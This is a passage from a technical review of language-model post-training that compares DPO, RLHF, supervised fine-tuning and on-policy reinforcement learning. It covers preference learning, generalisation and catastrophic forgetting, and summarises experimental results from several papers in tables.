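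The routes can also agree on a bad policy. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) analyses the case where the reference policy is much more likely to write the worse answer. In the earlier example with $\beta = 0.5$, ideal training multiplied the odds of the Ramaphosa answer by 7.4. If the reference policy wrote the Zuma answer ten times as often as the Ramaphosa answer, the optimal policy would still write the Zuma answer more often, and DPO's loss could fall without the ranking reversing.

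A related theorem concerns demonstrations. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) uses each demonstration as the preferred answer and the model's own sample as the rejected one. If the loss is linear, the average update is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{demonstrations}}\left[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

The second term is always zero, for the same reason that on-policy SFT has an implicit negative gradient. This leaves only the SFT update, so the samples contribute only noise. The result holds regardless of what the models can express, but it requires fresh samples and a linear loss. SODA, which beat SFT, met neither condition, because its rejected answers came from the untrained student and DPO's loss weights each pair differently.

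### The same data, with and without a reward model

In practice the two routes gave different results. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models, a family of small open language models, to summarise Reddit posts. After SFT on about 117,000 human summaries, they used the same 93,000 or so human preference pairs to train a policy with offline DPO and a separate reward model, both starting from the same SFT checkpoint. The reward model differed from the policy only in its output layer.

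For online DPO, the policy wrote 25 summaries per prompt, and the reward model's favourite and least favourite became a new pair. The policy wrote all of them in one batch before training, so this is online DPO in the loose sense. The loss, optimiser and settings were the same as for offline DPO. GPT-4o compared the results with human summaries on 600 posts, and *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives these win rates in its later version, averaged over three runs:

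| Training | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Offline DPO | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2 | – |
| Online DPO, starting from SFT | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Online DPO, starting from offline DPO | 59.3 | 59.4 |

Online DPO from the SFT model took as many steps as one pass of offline DPO but had a win rate about six points higher. Extra training doesn't explain the last row at 1.4B either, because a second pass of offline DPO helped much less. The advantage also appeared when Swamy and colleagues calculated, without GPT-4o, how well each policy met the common training objective.

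The experiment doesn't include SFT on the preferred summaries, so it compares ways of using preferences and doesn't show what better demonstrations would have achieved. The SFT model was also weak, winning only about a quarter of the time against the kind of summaries it was trained on.

### Five explanations that fall short

Swamy and colleagues examined five possible reasons for the online advantage.

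| Explanation | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback on the policy's own answers is more useful in itself | New samples help without new human labels | They do help, but the explanation gives no mechanism, since the labels come from the old pairs |
| Offline training fails to keep the policy close to the reference | The same regularisation on both sides closes the gap | The gap remains |
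| Online training is an easier optimisation problem | More samples labelled by the same reward model help further | Nearly tripling the prompts moves 56.1 to 56.6 and 60.8 to 61.2 |
| Reward models make better use of varied data than policies do | The gap shrinks when all pairs come from one model | Online DPO still raises the offline policy from 56.8 to 65.2 |
| Reward models judge unfamiliar answers better | They pick better summaries from new samples | They do, but they also judge familiar kinds of answer better, which needs explaining too |

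They don't claim to have ruled these factors out, and some of the tests are weak. DPO has the same formal penalty online and offline, but the penalty acts only on the answers in the training pairs. Offline, those pairs may not include the answers the policy has begun to write. The test with extra prompts shows that online training had enough samples, but it doesn't rule out that the original samples made learning easier.

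In one test, Swamy and colleagues sampled both summaries in each pair from the SFT model and had GPT-4o choose, which made the offline pairs on-policy at the start. Online DPO from the SFT model scored 58.8, only 2.0 points above offline DPO, whereas the gap in the main experiment was 6.4 points. Swamy and colleagues explain that the online arm was merely relabelling similar samples with a less reliable judge. But the smaller gap also suggests that much of the original advantage came from the match between the samples and the policy, as Tang and colleagues had proposed.

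One measure of how well a model judges summaries is the likelihood it assigns to people's choices on held-out pairs, where guessing gives 0.5. At 1.4B parameters, a separate reward model reached 0.593, a policy used as its own reward model reached 0.567, and a DPO policy reached 0.526. The order was the same at 2.8B, and also when each model picked the best of 25 summaries. But the reward model's learning rate was ten times higher than DPO's, which may account for some of its lead in likelihood.

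### A simple judge narrows the search

Swamy and colleagues favour an explanation based on the generation-verification gap, which is that for many tasks, judging an answer is simpler than producing one. They mention learning to navigate a maze. Suppose a maze has 100 cells and the learner knows the map but not the location of the goal. A policy that picks one of four directions in every cell is one of $4^{100}$ possibilities, so specifying it takes 200 bits. A judge only needs to know which cell is the goal, which takes fewer than seven bits. Once the learner knows the goal, it can work out the directions without more data.

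On this account, reward modeling fits a simple reward function to the preferences, and reinforcement learning then finds the best policy for that function. Together, these steps limit the search to policies that are optimal for some simple reward function, whereas offline training searches all policies. Swamy and colleagues prove that RLHF is then equivalent to maximum-likelihood training restricted to this smaller set, provided the policy model can represent every policy in it.

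No step adds information about people's preferences. The narrowing comes from an assumption, not found in the data, that the right judge is simple. Reward models and policies usually have nearly the same architecture, so the assumption can't rest on the reward model being smaller. Swamy and colleagues instead rely on evidence that neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple functions, even when they are large enough to learn complicated ones.

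DPO contains a reward model too, but a more complicated one. To choose each token well, a policy has to account for everything that could follow it. For training with an entropy bonus, the ideal score of a partial answer is

$$Q(x, y_{\leq t}) = \log \sum_{y \text{ beginning with } y_{\leq t}} e^{\,r(x,y)}$$

The score for the first word of a summary is a sum over every summary that could begin with that word. Computing these scores from a reward means solving a reinforcement learning problem. DPO tries to learn the result of that calculation directly from the preference pairs.

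Swamy and colleagues varied the size of the reward model and found evidence that summaries are easier to judge than to write. A 1.4-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of a 6.9-billion-parameter policy's summaries almost as well as a reward model of the policy's own size. A larger reward model didn't help a small policy, while larger policies wrote better summaries. The reward models could also have stopped improving with size because they all learned from the same limited data, so this evidence is only suggestive.

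### Removing the gap

If this explanation is right, online training should stop helping when judging is no easier than writing. Swamy and colleagues tested two such tasks. In one, the 1.4-billion-parameter model wrote two-word summaries, so each word choice had at most one later word to account for. In the other, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a hidden human summary appear in the model's summary in the same order. Scoring a summary perfectly would require the hidden one, and anyone who had it could write a perfect summary by copying it.

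| Task | Offline DPO | Online DPO, starting from offline DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries, win rate | 49.7 | 59.3 |
| Two-word summaries, win rate | 21.9 | 23.2 |
| Ordinary summaries, ROUGE-L | 0.354 | 0.352 |

The online advantage almost disappeared in both. Offline DPO hadn't reached a ceiling on ROUGE-L, since a second pass raised the score to 0.358.

Both tests changed more than the gap in difficulty between judging and writing. Swamy and colleagues sampled at a low temperature, which favors a model's likeliest answers, so the 25 two-word summaries of one post were probably often identical or nearly so. The reward model's best and worst choices would then differ too little to be of much use in training. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model had no access to the hidden summaries of new posts, so its labels may simply have been poor. Any theory in which online training depends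 on an accurate reward model would predict the same failure. A better test would use a task where judging and writing are both easy to learn.

*Aletheia* (2026) trains models to judge code and finds that online training does better. GRPO beat offline DPO by 23.3 points with 1.5-billion-parameter models and by 6.7 points with 14-billion-parameter ones. This fits the explanation that online training helps when checking an answer is easier than producing it. Even when the answer is itself a judgement, reaching it takes work, while checking it is trivial if the training data already contain the right verdict. The comparison also changes the loss along with the sampling, so the advantage may not come from sampling alone.

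### Does judging require learning to write?

The strongest challenge concerns why policies make worse reward models. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy can learn to rank answers correctly without learning to produce them. DPO's implicit reward depends on how much an answer's probability has changed, not on how high it is. The policy can therefore score every correct answer above every wrong one by a margin $\delta$ without raising the total probability of correct answers by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta = \beta = 0.1$, that factor is 2.7, so a correct answer that starts with a one in a billion chance could stay below three in a billion and still be ranked correctly.

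If policies judge badly because they have to learn the harder task of generation, a policy should judge much worse than a separate reward model when generating answers is much harder than checking them. One experiment tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check and, as far as anyone knows, hard to find in general. A policy based on Pythia-1B never generated a correct route, but it told correct routes from wrong ones in 99.3% of unseen pairs, slightly better than the reward model's 98.0%.

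Razin and colleagues instead attribute the difference to wording. A policy's reward depends on the particular tokens in an answer, so raising the reward of one answer may not raise that of a paraphrase, and can lower it. A separate reward model scores the whole answer from the network's internal representation of it, which paraphrases are more likely to share. In tests with six models, separate reward models did better on paraphrased and translated answers, but policies did as well or better when the subject changed to maths or code.

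This could explain why online training does better even without a generation-verification gap. The reward model would apply what it learned from the old pairs to new answers with different wording, which direct training does less well. The two-word test can't distinguish between the theories, because two words leave little room for paraphrase. The Hamiltonian result also supports part of Swamy and colleagues' argument, since that policy learned from preference pairs to judge answers but still couldn't write them. The dispute is about why reward models generalise better, and both causes could contribute.

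### When the models can't express the ideal

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, drop the assumption that the models can represent the true reward and the best policy. For unlimited data and perfect optimisation, they prove the following:

| What the models can represent | Result |
|---|---|
| The true reward and the best policy | RLHF and DPO are equal |
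| The true reward only | RLHF is at least as good, and online DPO can't always catch up |
| The best policy only | DPO is at least as good |
| Neither, with the same limits on both | RLHF and offline DPO are equal, but online DPO can beat both |

The case where only the reward is simple enough to represent corresponds to a generation-verification gap. The final row seems to show that on-policy samples can help without such a gap, but it doesn't solve the original puzzle, because online DPO in this analysis gets new labels from the true preferences. In the Pythia experiments, the labels came from a reward model trained on the old pairs.

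Shi and colleagues also show that a simple reward can reduce the data needed. Suppose an answer has $d$ measurable features and people care about only $k$ of them. In a problem with two-token answers, a reward model's error shrinks in proportion to $k \log d / n$ with $n$ preference pairs, while DPO's shrinks in proportion to $d/n$. With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, the rates are about $69/n$ and $1000/n$, so DPO would need roughly 14 times as many pairs, ignoring constants. This is because, as Swamy and colleagues explain, the scores DPO learns combine the reward with what the base model is likely to write next, and the combination may depend on every feature even if the reward depends on few. The reward model's faster rate requires a search over sets of features that is usually too slow, and the practical alternative has a weaker guarantee.

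Their experiments with GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model, match the theory. RLHF did better than DPO when they froze half of the policy's layers, and worse when they weakened the reward model instead. When they reduced the preference data from 9,000 pairs to 1,000, the separate reward model outperformed DPO's implicit one.

Other theorists give more weight to which answers the data cover. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) argues that on-policy DPO accelerates because each better policy produces more informative samples for the next round. But the paper also constructs a sampling plan, designed before training, that is guaranteed to converge in two rounds. On-policy sampling may therefore be a convenient way to get good coverage, but not the only one. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data*,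 reach a similar view for reward-weighted training. They analyse methods that refresh their samples only once every $S$ steps, so that each stage imitates a fixed, reward-weighted set of answers, and find benefits in using somewhat outdated samples.

### What the gap predicts for SFT

On this account, SFT should have the smallest disadvantage against on-policy training when answers are as easy to produce as to check, which is probably true of short factual answers. To check that Cyril Ramaphosa is the president of South Africa, a model must have learned that fact, and a model that has learned it can usually produce it when asked. The evidence is mixed. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites an earlier test of Qwen-2 that found no generation-verification gap on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. Its own experiments with invented facts found a clear gap, but only over a certain range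 of exposure to each fact during training.

The gap also depends on the particular models. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), training a 1.7-billion-parameter judge on its own answers helped the policy no more than prompting an untrained judge of the same size. Even if a task is easier to check than to solve in principle, the developer needs a judge that checks answers better than the policy does.

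More data should help SFT as well. Swamy and colleagues predict that the online advantage disappears with unlimited data, because the examples would then show what the policy should do in every situation. In their summarisation experiment, the advantage stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points as they varied the share of the preference pairs, so the full set was probably far too small for it to disappear. A teacher model that can answer any number of prompts brings SFT closer to unlimited data than human annotators can.

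The consistency of the demonstrations also matters. *Learn from What We HAVE* (2025), a robotics paper, restates a theorem about learning from experts who solve the same problem in different ways. An imitator's shortfall in reward is at least proportional to $\sigma\sqrt{1/n}$, where $\sigma$ measures how much the experts vary and $n$ is the number of demonstrations. A learned judge's error shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. With 100 times as much data, the lower bound on the imitator's shortfall falls by a factor of 10, while the judge's error falls by a factor of 100. When $\sigma$ is small, the imitator's disadvantage is small, which may be one reason SFT did so well when a single model, GPT-4, wrote all the demonstrations.

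*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies SFT on questions with many correct answers, such as proof problems, where the learner needs to produce only one. If the demonstrator's behaviour belongs to a small enough set of policies, SFT, which is maximum-likelihood training, learns to answer nearly as well as the demonstrator. But if only the rule for what counts as correct is simple, and the demonstrator chooses arbitrarily among correct answers, SFT can fail because it tries to reproduce those choices.

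Joshi and colleagues give a different algorithm that succeeds in the second case. The number of examples it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible rules. It learns from the same correct demonstrations as SFT, without rewards or preference labels. So in theory, a learner can benefit from a simple standard of correctness without any feedback on its own answers.

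## Does supervised fine-tuning generalise worse and forget more?

Most of the experiments so far test models on tasks close to their training data. Even if two models score the same on these tasks, one may fail when the task changes slightly, or lose skills unrelated to the new task. Researchers call success on changed tasks out-of-distribution generalisation and the loss of old skills catastrophic forgetting. SFT has a bad reputation for both, based largely on a few experiments from 2025.

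### Cards and street directions

The slogan for this reputation is the title of a paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that takes both text and images. In their card game, the model has to combine the values of four playing cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt gives the new values. With a 2, a 4, an 8 and a king, the model can answer 10 + 8 + 4 + 2 in training, but in the test it needs a different equation, such as 13 × 2 − 8 ÷ 4.

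In the other task, the model follows directions through the streets of New York. It trains on compass commands such as "north" and is tested on relative ones such as "left". Chu and colleagues also changed the images, switching from black suits to red ones and from New York to other cities.

Training began with a round of SFT, then continued from that checkpoint with either more SFT on expert answers or PPO, using the same amount of computation for each. The table gives the percentage of card games solved and, for the changed commands, the percentage of correct steps. The scores for other cities correspond to 3, 2 and 14 of the 18 test routes.

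| Change in the test | Shared starting point | After more SFT | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card values, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Commands, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Commands, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Card colour | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Other cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

More SFT made the model worse in all six tests, and PPO made it better. But PPO's gains with changed card values were small and depended on repeated attempts. During PPO, a program checked each answer, and the model could try again after seeing the result. In the text version, PPO added 0.5 points with one attempt and 6.0 points with ten. The SFT data contained single correct answers and no retries.

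Chu and colleagues therefore also ran SFT on transcripts that included mistakes and the checker's messages. The score under the changed rule still fell, and they concluded that the problem was SFT itself, not its data. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026), a theoretical paper on self-correction, uses this test to support the same conclusion. But only the attempts varied across the transcripts. Face cards still counted as 10, so a model could fit every example while ignoring the stated rule.

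PPO training used the same fixed rule without doing the same damage, so the data can't be the whole explanation either. But when Chu and colleagues started PPO from a badly overfitted SFT checkpoint, it couldn't restore performance under the new rule. When they skipped SFT, the base model gave rambling answers, earned no usable reward and never improved.

### A prompt that never varies

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, repeated the card game and added Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 3,981 positions from small one-box puzzles, each paired with a correct move (up, down, left or right). They then renamed the moves in the test prompts, for example using 1 for up and 2 for down. After SFT, both models solved over 90% of puzzles under the original names and none under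 the new ones.

A model could fail in this way because it can't solve the puzzle or because it ignores the new names. To tell these apart, Lin and colleagues built a "fake environment" where the prompt specifies numbers but the scoring program accepts only the old words, so a model succeeds only if it ignores the prompt. Qwen solved 93% of these puzzles and Llama 90%, so both could still solve the puzzle but were ignoring the prompt. Llama also ignored the prompt in the card game, scoring 68% in the fake version and 71% in the ordinary one. Qwen scored only 1% in the fake card game and still had some success when the card values changed, so ignoring the prompt explains three of the four failures.

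Both models followed the changed instructions fairly well early in training but lost this ability as SFT continued, so their poor generalisation was partly due to forgetting.

The repair left the loss alone. For every Sokoban example, Lin and colleagues drew four random words, stated in the prompt which move each one stood for, and used them in the answer. In the card game, they gave the face cards various values, such as 8 for all three. They also tried demonstrations with worked reasoning in place of bare answers. These are the success rates for Qwen, in per cent:

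| Training | Sokoban, original | Numbered moves | Larger grid, two boxes | Cards, original | Faces count 5 | Faces count 11, 12, 13 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 98 | 0 | 19 | 61 | 23 | 6 | 0 |
| SFT on answers, varied prompts | 91 | 89 | 9 | 78 | 71 | 7 | 1 |
| SFT on reasoning | 100 | 80 | 28 | 95 | 90 | 86 | 26 |
| SFT on reasoning, varied prompts | 100 | 98 | 40 | 96 | 93 | 89 | 29 |
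| GRPO after brief SFT | 90 | 69 | 10 | 93 | 80 | 80 | 22 |

Varied prompts almost completely fixed the failures on renamed moves. In the card game, they raised the score on the original test, with face cards worth 11, 12 and 13, only from 6% to 7%. The table therefore doesn't support Lin and colleagues' claim that varied prompts also resolve the failures Chu and colleagues reported in that game. The model had never seen numbers above 10 in training, and reading the rule correctly helps little when it has to write the equation without working it out. Worked reasoning raised the score to 86%. It also helped with harder puzzles, where varied prompts alone did not.

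The reasoning in the SFT data came from another model, Qwen3-8B, which Lin and colleagues had first trained on each task with reinforcement learning. They sampled 16 solutions per problem from it and kept the correct ones. The experiment therefore shows that the SFT loss can teach a skill that carries over to new rules and harder problems, but not that a developer could have obtained the skill without reinforcement learning.

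The reinforcement learning baseline was also uneven. Llama trained this way reached only 43% on ordinary Sokoban, though it beat the best SFT model on five-card problems by 37% to 23%. The comparison includes no reinforcement learning run with varied prompts. Lin and colleagues also picked each method's best checkpoint by its average test score, so the table would not show any later collapse.

### Does training on maths help elsewhere?

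Puzzles with renamed moves are an artificial test. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base only on maths problems and tested it on other subjects. They ran SFT on correct solutions with long reasoning from Qwen3-32B, and reinforcement learning using GRPO with a reward for the right final answer. Each score below is the mean of four benchmarks.

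| Training | Maths | Other reasoning | Tests that need little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| SFT | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| GRPO | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

SFT improved other kinds of reasoning on average, although its coding score fell from 29.7 to 21.9. The largest drops were on simpler tests. The score for following precise instructions (IFEval) fell from 69.2 to 42.3, and the score for spotting made-up facts (HaluEval) fell from 35.7 to 2.3. HaluEval uses yes-or-no questions, so guessing would score about 50. A score of 2.3 suggests that the model had mostly stopped answering in a form the scoring program could read. When Huan and colleagues asked the SFT model for a resignation email, it began reasoning at length and repeatedly wrote "Wait".

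Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, used the same base model and teacher but got a different result. After one pass over 20,480 maths solutions, they saw the familiar pattern of better maths and worse instruction following, but they kept training. Scores on several other tasks fell at first, then recovered and ended above the base model's. After eight passes, IFEval had risen from 64.2 to 68.9, HaluEval from 54.7 to 72.8 and a coding test from 37.5 to 55.1. Answers became very long during the dip and shorter again during the recovery.

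Repetition mattered more than the number of different examples. After 640 training steps, a model trained for eight passes over 2,500 solutions scored 61.7 on AIME 2024 and 59.9 on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. A model trained for the same number of steps, but with one pass over all 20,480 solutions, scored 48.0 and 46.8. Huan and colleagues may therefore have tested their SFT model during the dip.

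The recovery depends on the data and the model. SFT on NuminaMath, a maths dataset with lower-quality solutions, left the same model at 52.8 on IFEval and 20.4 on coding, well below where it began. InternLM2.5-20B, an older base model, still followed instructions slightly worse after eight passes over the good data. Weaker models copied the length of the reasoning but gained little from it. Even the successful models complied more readily with harmful requests. Ren and colleagues compare SFT mainly with the model before fine-tuning, so they show that SFT can generalise, but not that it generalises as well as reinforcement learning.

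*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison with Qwen2.5-7B. GRPO on maths problems raised the model's average score on 12 other reasoning tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct solution per problem did about as well in maths but gained less on the other tasks. GRPO had learned from eight attempts per problem, however, so Hou and colleagues ran SFT on eight solutions per problem too, about 138,000 in total, of which about 98,000 ended in a wrong answer. SFT then generalised to the other tasks about as well as GRPO, perhaps because failed solutions still contain many correct steps.

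SFT did better than GRPO when 10% of the solutions came from the larger Qwen3-14B. The other 90% came from the model already trained with GRPO, so here too SFT was partly reproducing what that model had learned through reinforcement learning. In the smaller experiment with one solution per problem, training on solutions from the GRPO-trained model also generalised better than training on solutions from the stronger Qwen3-14B.

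Answer format also affects these averages. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, the model scored 45.7 after GRPO and 1.1 after SFT on Qwen3-14B's solutions. Guessing would score about 10, so the SFT model probably failed to answer in the required format. This benchmark accounts for 3.7 points of the gap in the 12-task average. Users would notice such a fault too, but it's much easier to fix than a loss of reasoning ability.

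The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) attributes SFT's failures more to unfavourable training conditions than to an inherent inability. The newer experiments support this, but the favourable conditions often include training on solutions from a model trained with reinforcement learning.

### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

Huan and colleagues also measured how far training had moved each model. On IFEval's prompts, which have nothing to do with maths, the KL divergence from the base model was 0.019 after GRPO and 0.283, about 15 times as large, after SFT on solutions without long reasoning. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that a distance of this kind predicts how much a model forgets.

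Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and a robot model on picking up a can. The SFT solutions came from DeepSeek-R1 for maths and from GPT-4o for chemistry. GRPO used a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. Because the learning rate affects both learning and forgetting, they trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs between the two that each method reached. At equal accuracy on the new task, GRPO left the language model's scores on six unrelated benchmarks almost unchanged, while SFT lowered them substantially, most of all after training on maths. In chemistry, models with 7 and 14 billion parameters showed the same trade-off under SFT.

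The quantity that best predicted forgetting was

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\,\sim\,\text{new task}}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\pi$ the trained one. It requires only prompts from the new task, so a developer can track it without knowing which old skills are at risk. A curve fitted to this quantity explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models. In a toy problem it explained 96%, while measures of how much the network's weights had changed explained between 34% and 58%.

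In the toy problem, a small network sees a handwritten digit and has to name any digit of the same parity. For a picture of a 4, every even digit is a correct answer. Forgetting is the loss of accuracy on pictures of clothing, which the network had learned earlier. Suppose the starting network responds to a particular 4 with "4" 45% of the time, "0" 5%, other even digits 20% and odd digits 30%. Two policies that never make a mistake can be very different distances from it:

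| Policy | "4" | "0" | Other even | Odd | KL from the starting network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the odd answers, keep the other proportions | 64% | 7% | 29% | 0% | 0.36 |
| Always answer "0" | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 3.00 |

The KL here averages over the new policy's answers, while the KL in the law above averages over the starting model's. In the toy problem, the two directions predicted forgetting almost equally well. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the correct policy closest to the starting model, shown in the first row. This is because reinforcement learning starts from the answers the model already gives and removes the wrong ones. SFT fits whatever labels it is given, so if a teacher labels every even digit "0", SFT learns the policy in the second row.

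If forgetting depends on the distance rather than the loss, SFT on well-chosen labels should forget as little as reinforcement learning. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the closest correct policy for each image and sampled labels from it. SFT on these labels forgot less than GRPO did. SFT on the answers of a network already trained with reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off.

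### Fresh samples or negative examples?

Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions to test whether fresh samples or negative examples protect old skills. GRPO uses both, SFT uses neither, and on-policy SFT uses only fresh samples. SimPO, a relative of DPO, contrasts a fixed set of correct answers with incorrect ones from another model. The two on-policy methods, GRPO and on-policy SFT, caused little forgetting and kept the model close to where it started, while SimPO behaved much like SFT.

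This is good evidence that adding negative examples to off-policy data doesn't prevent forgetting, at least when another model wrote those examples. It is weaker evidence that negative gradients are irrelevant, because on-policy SFT has an implicit negative gradient. GRPO and on-policy SFT therefore update the policy in much the same direction for any one prompt, differing mainly in the size of the update.

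Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with larger models in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models on IFEval, MMLU or Countdown, a puzzle like the card game but with arbitrary numbers and targets. The SFT answers came from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and were filtered for correctness. Each cell below shows the gain on the trained task, then the average loss on the other tasks, which included MATH and two safety tests. A negative loss means the other scores improved on average.

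| Model | Trained task | SFT | GRPO | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | IFEval | 25.2, 27.8 | 18.4, 3.4 | 17.8, 7.7 |
| | MMLU | 11.1, 38.5 | 14.6, −0.2 | 8.6, −0.1 |
| | Countdown | 25.5, 36.4 | 60.4, −0.5 | 7.5, −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | IFEval | 24.2, 5.6 | 17.0, 0.2 | 5.7, 2.9 |
| | MMLU | 9.4, 14.6 | 8.4, 0.2 | 6.4, −0.6 |
| | Countdown | 10.4, 29.2 | 29.2, −0.3 | 11.9, −0.1 |

SFT produced the largest gain on IFEval, as it had in the comparison with RLSR, but it reduced performance on other tasks far more. Llama's win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval also fell, from 41.6% to zero after SFT on Countdown, whereas it was 42.0% after GRPO.

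REINFORCE is an older method that doesn't compare each answer's reward with the average. Models often learned less from it than from GRPO, which could explain why they forgot little. But on Countdown, Qwen gained about as much from REINFORCE as from SFT and lost nothing on other tasks, whereas with SFT it lost 29 points on them. Removing GRPO's KL penalty also made little difference in most cases. Chen and colleagues conclude that the on-policy samples protect the old skills.

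### How fresh do the samples need to be?

The same project tested filtered imitation with a single round of sampling. The starting model wrote five answers per prompt, then underwent SFT on the correct ones for two epochs (passes over the data). The model still forgot a great deal, even though it trained only on its own text. After training on MMLU this way, Llama-3.2-1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 0.3 after GRPO.

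This result fits poorly with the theory in *RL's Razor*. If a model fitted the starting policy's correct answers perfectly, it would arrive at the closest correct policy, as in the first row of the digit example. In practice, the KL divergence reached 39, against 4 for GRPO. A likely reason is that SFT trains repeatedly on at most five correct answers per prompt rather than the full range, which makes those particular sentences more probable. With fresh samples, such accidental shifts tend to cancel out because the next batch comes from the updated model.

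Generating new samples once per epoch was enough to avoid most of the forgetting. Chen and colleagues trained two Qwen models this way on IFEval and MMLU until accuracy matched that of SFT on the 70-billion-parameter model's answers, and found mild or no forgetting. SFT on the answers generated during GRPO training also caused only slightly more forgetting than GRPO itself. Sampling once per epoch is much simpler than sampling at every step, but it may not be enough for every task. When Zhao and colleagues trained models to write shorter solutions, accuracy fell even though the samples were at most 50 steps old.

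KL and forgetting were less closely linked here than in *RL's Razor*. The correlation was 0.52, so KL accounted for about a quarter of the variation in forgetting. Pooling the three tasks would weaken the correlation even if the law held within each one, because KL values on Countdown were often more than ten times those on MMLU. But the law sometimes failed within a single task too. On MMLU, training Llama-3.2-1B on the larger model's answers led to a higher KL than training it on its own answers, but less forgetting.

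Chen and colleagues simulated why on-policy training might protect old skills, using one bell curve for old knowledge and one for the new task. When the model was a single curve that had to stretch or move, SFT forgot slightly less. One might expect this because SFT is mode-covering and should keep some probability on all the model's old answers, while mode-seeking reinforcement learning should shift probability to better ones. When the model had a separate curve for each, reinforcement learning moved the new one into place and left the old one nearly intact, while SFT drew probability away from old knowledge. The SFT samples came only from the new task, so the data did nothing to hold the old curve in place. Reinforcement learning also began to forget when the new task was far from anything the model already did.

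### What better data can prevent

A developer with excellent demonstrations from experts or a stronger model can prevent some of these losses without sampling from the student. Ignored instructions are the easiest to fix. The developer can vary anything that may change in use, such as command names or the required format, across the training prompts and adjust the answers to match, but this requires knowing in advance what will vary. Penalising changes to the model's weights works less well. In tests by Lin and colleagues, the strongest such penalty raised Llama's success with numbered Sokoban moves from 0% to 62%, but lowered its success in the ordinary card game from 71% to 15%.

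If the model will face harder problems than those in the data, the demonstrations should include reasoning. Ren and colleagues' results support training for several passes on carefully checked solutions. A developer can take the reasoning from an existing model and avoid paying for reinforcement learning, though someone else may have paid for it when training that model.

Checking that the demonstrations are correct doesn't prevent forgetting, since SFT still caused it in *Retaining by Doing*, where every answer had passed a check. The digit experiment suggests that it may help to sample several correct solutions from the teacher and keep the one to which the student assigns the highest probability, though Shenfeld and colleagues tested this principle directly only on the toy problem. Another option is to mix in demonstrations of the skills worth keeping. The forgetting experiments trained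 models on one task at a time, so they probably caused more forgetting than broad recipes such as Tülu 3, whose demonstrations cover many skills at once.

The model's own samples become important when the developer can't list the skills to protect or has no demonstrations of them. The developer can still use the SFT loss by drawing new samples every epoch, but this requires a way to check answers and a model that sometimes gets them right. Self-distillation, which uses a model's own outputs as training targets, has been proposed for tasks where no checker exists. If the model never succeeds at the new task, it has to imitate demonstrations first and train on its own samples later. It's unclear when to switch. Chu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning couldn't fix an overfitted model, which favours a short SFT stage, but Ren and colleagues found that a short stage can leave the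 model worse at following instructions than it was before.

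## For reasoning, does a model gain more from a teacher's solutions or from its own reinforcement learning?

In mathematics and programming, a program can often check whether an answer is right, so a developer can use reinforcement learning, letting a model practise on problems and rewarding its correct answers. The developer can also train the model to imitate solutions from a teacher, a model that already reasons well. Published comparisons mostly favour learning from a teacher for small models, but the best teachers learned to reason through reinforcement learning.

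DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, took practice without a teacher furthest with R1-Zero, which *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes. R1-Zero began as a base model and had no SFT. At each step it wrote 16 solutions to each of 32 problems, and a program rewarded right answers in the required format. GRPO then gave every token in a solution the same weight, which depended on how the solution's reward $r_i$ compared with the rest of its group:

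$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

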